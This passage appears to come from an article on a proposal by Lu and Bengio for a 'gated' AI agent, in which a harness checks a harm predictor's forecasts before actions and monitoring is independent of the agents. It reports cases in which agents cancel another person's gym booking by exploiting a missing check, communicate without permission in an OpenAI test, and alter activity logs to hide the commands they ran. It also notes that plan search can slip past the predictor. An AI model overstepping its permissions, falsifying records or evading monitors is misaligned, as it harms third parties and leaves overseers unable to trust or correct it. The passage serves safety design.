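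The idea has since become more central to the project. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin writes that the main practical objection to the Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents". He reports that Bengio now believes an extended design can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so it does not establish this.

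Lu and Bengio describe how a gated agent could work. A separate layer of software, called the harness, controls the scaffold's tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action, the harness combines the predictor's forecast with other checks, such as whether the agent has permission. It can then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative.

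They give an example of what can happen without such checks. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. In a gated design, the cancellation would have been a separate proposal, and checking whose reservation it was could have stopped it.

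Being able to see what agents do helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that agents in a cybersecurity test were communicating without permission, but they did not recognise the wider danger. The tests continued until a broader investigation began on July 19. Some agents had also found ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio therefore recommend monitoring that agents cannot detect or alter, with a one-way channel that copies the agents' actions to an independent system.

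Checking also requires fewer queries when the loop stays inside the provider's system. Each guardrail check takes two queries, so checking 200 forecasts for an outside user adds 400. If the provider runs the loop and keeps the forecasts internal, it can limit checks to the 20 actions that affect the world, which adds 40. The provider also knows which action the loop has chosen, which an outside user may never reveal.

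That is a practical argument for offering a gated agent instead of selling unlimited forecasts and forbidding customers to act on them automatically. But the gate still relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, and a loop that searches many plans will tend to find those whose harms the predictor underestimates. A competitor can also save money by leaving out the checks. To compete, the gated agent would then need to perform better because of its checks, or a law would need to require everyone to use them.
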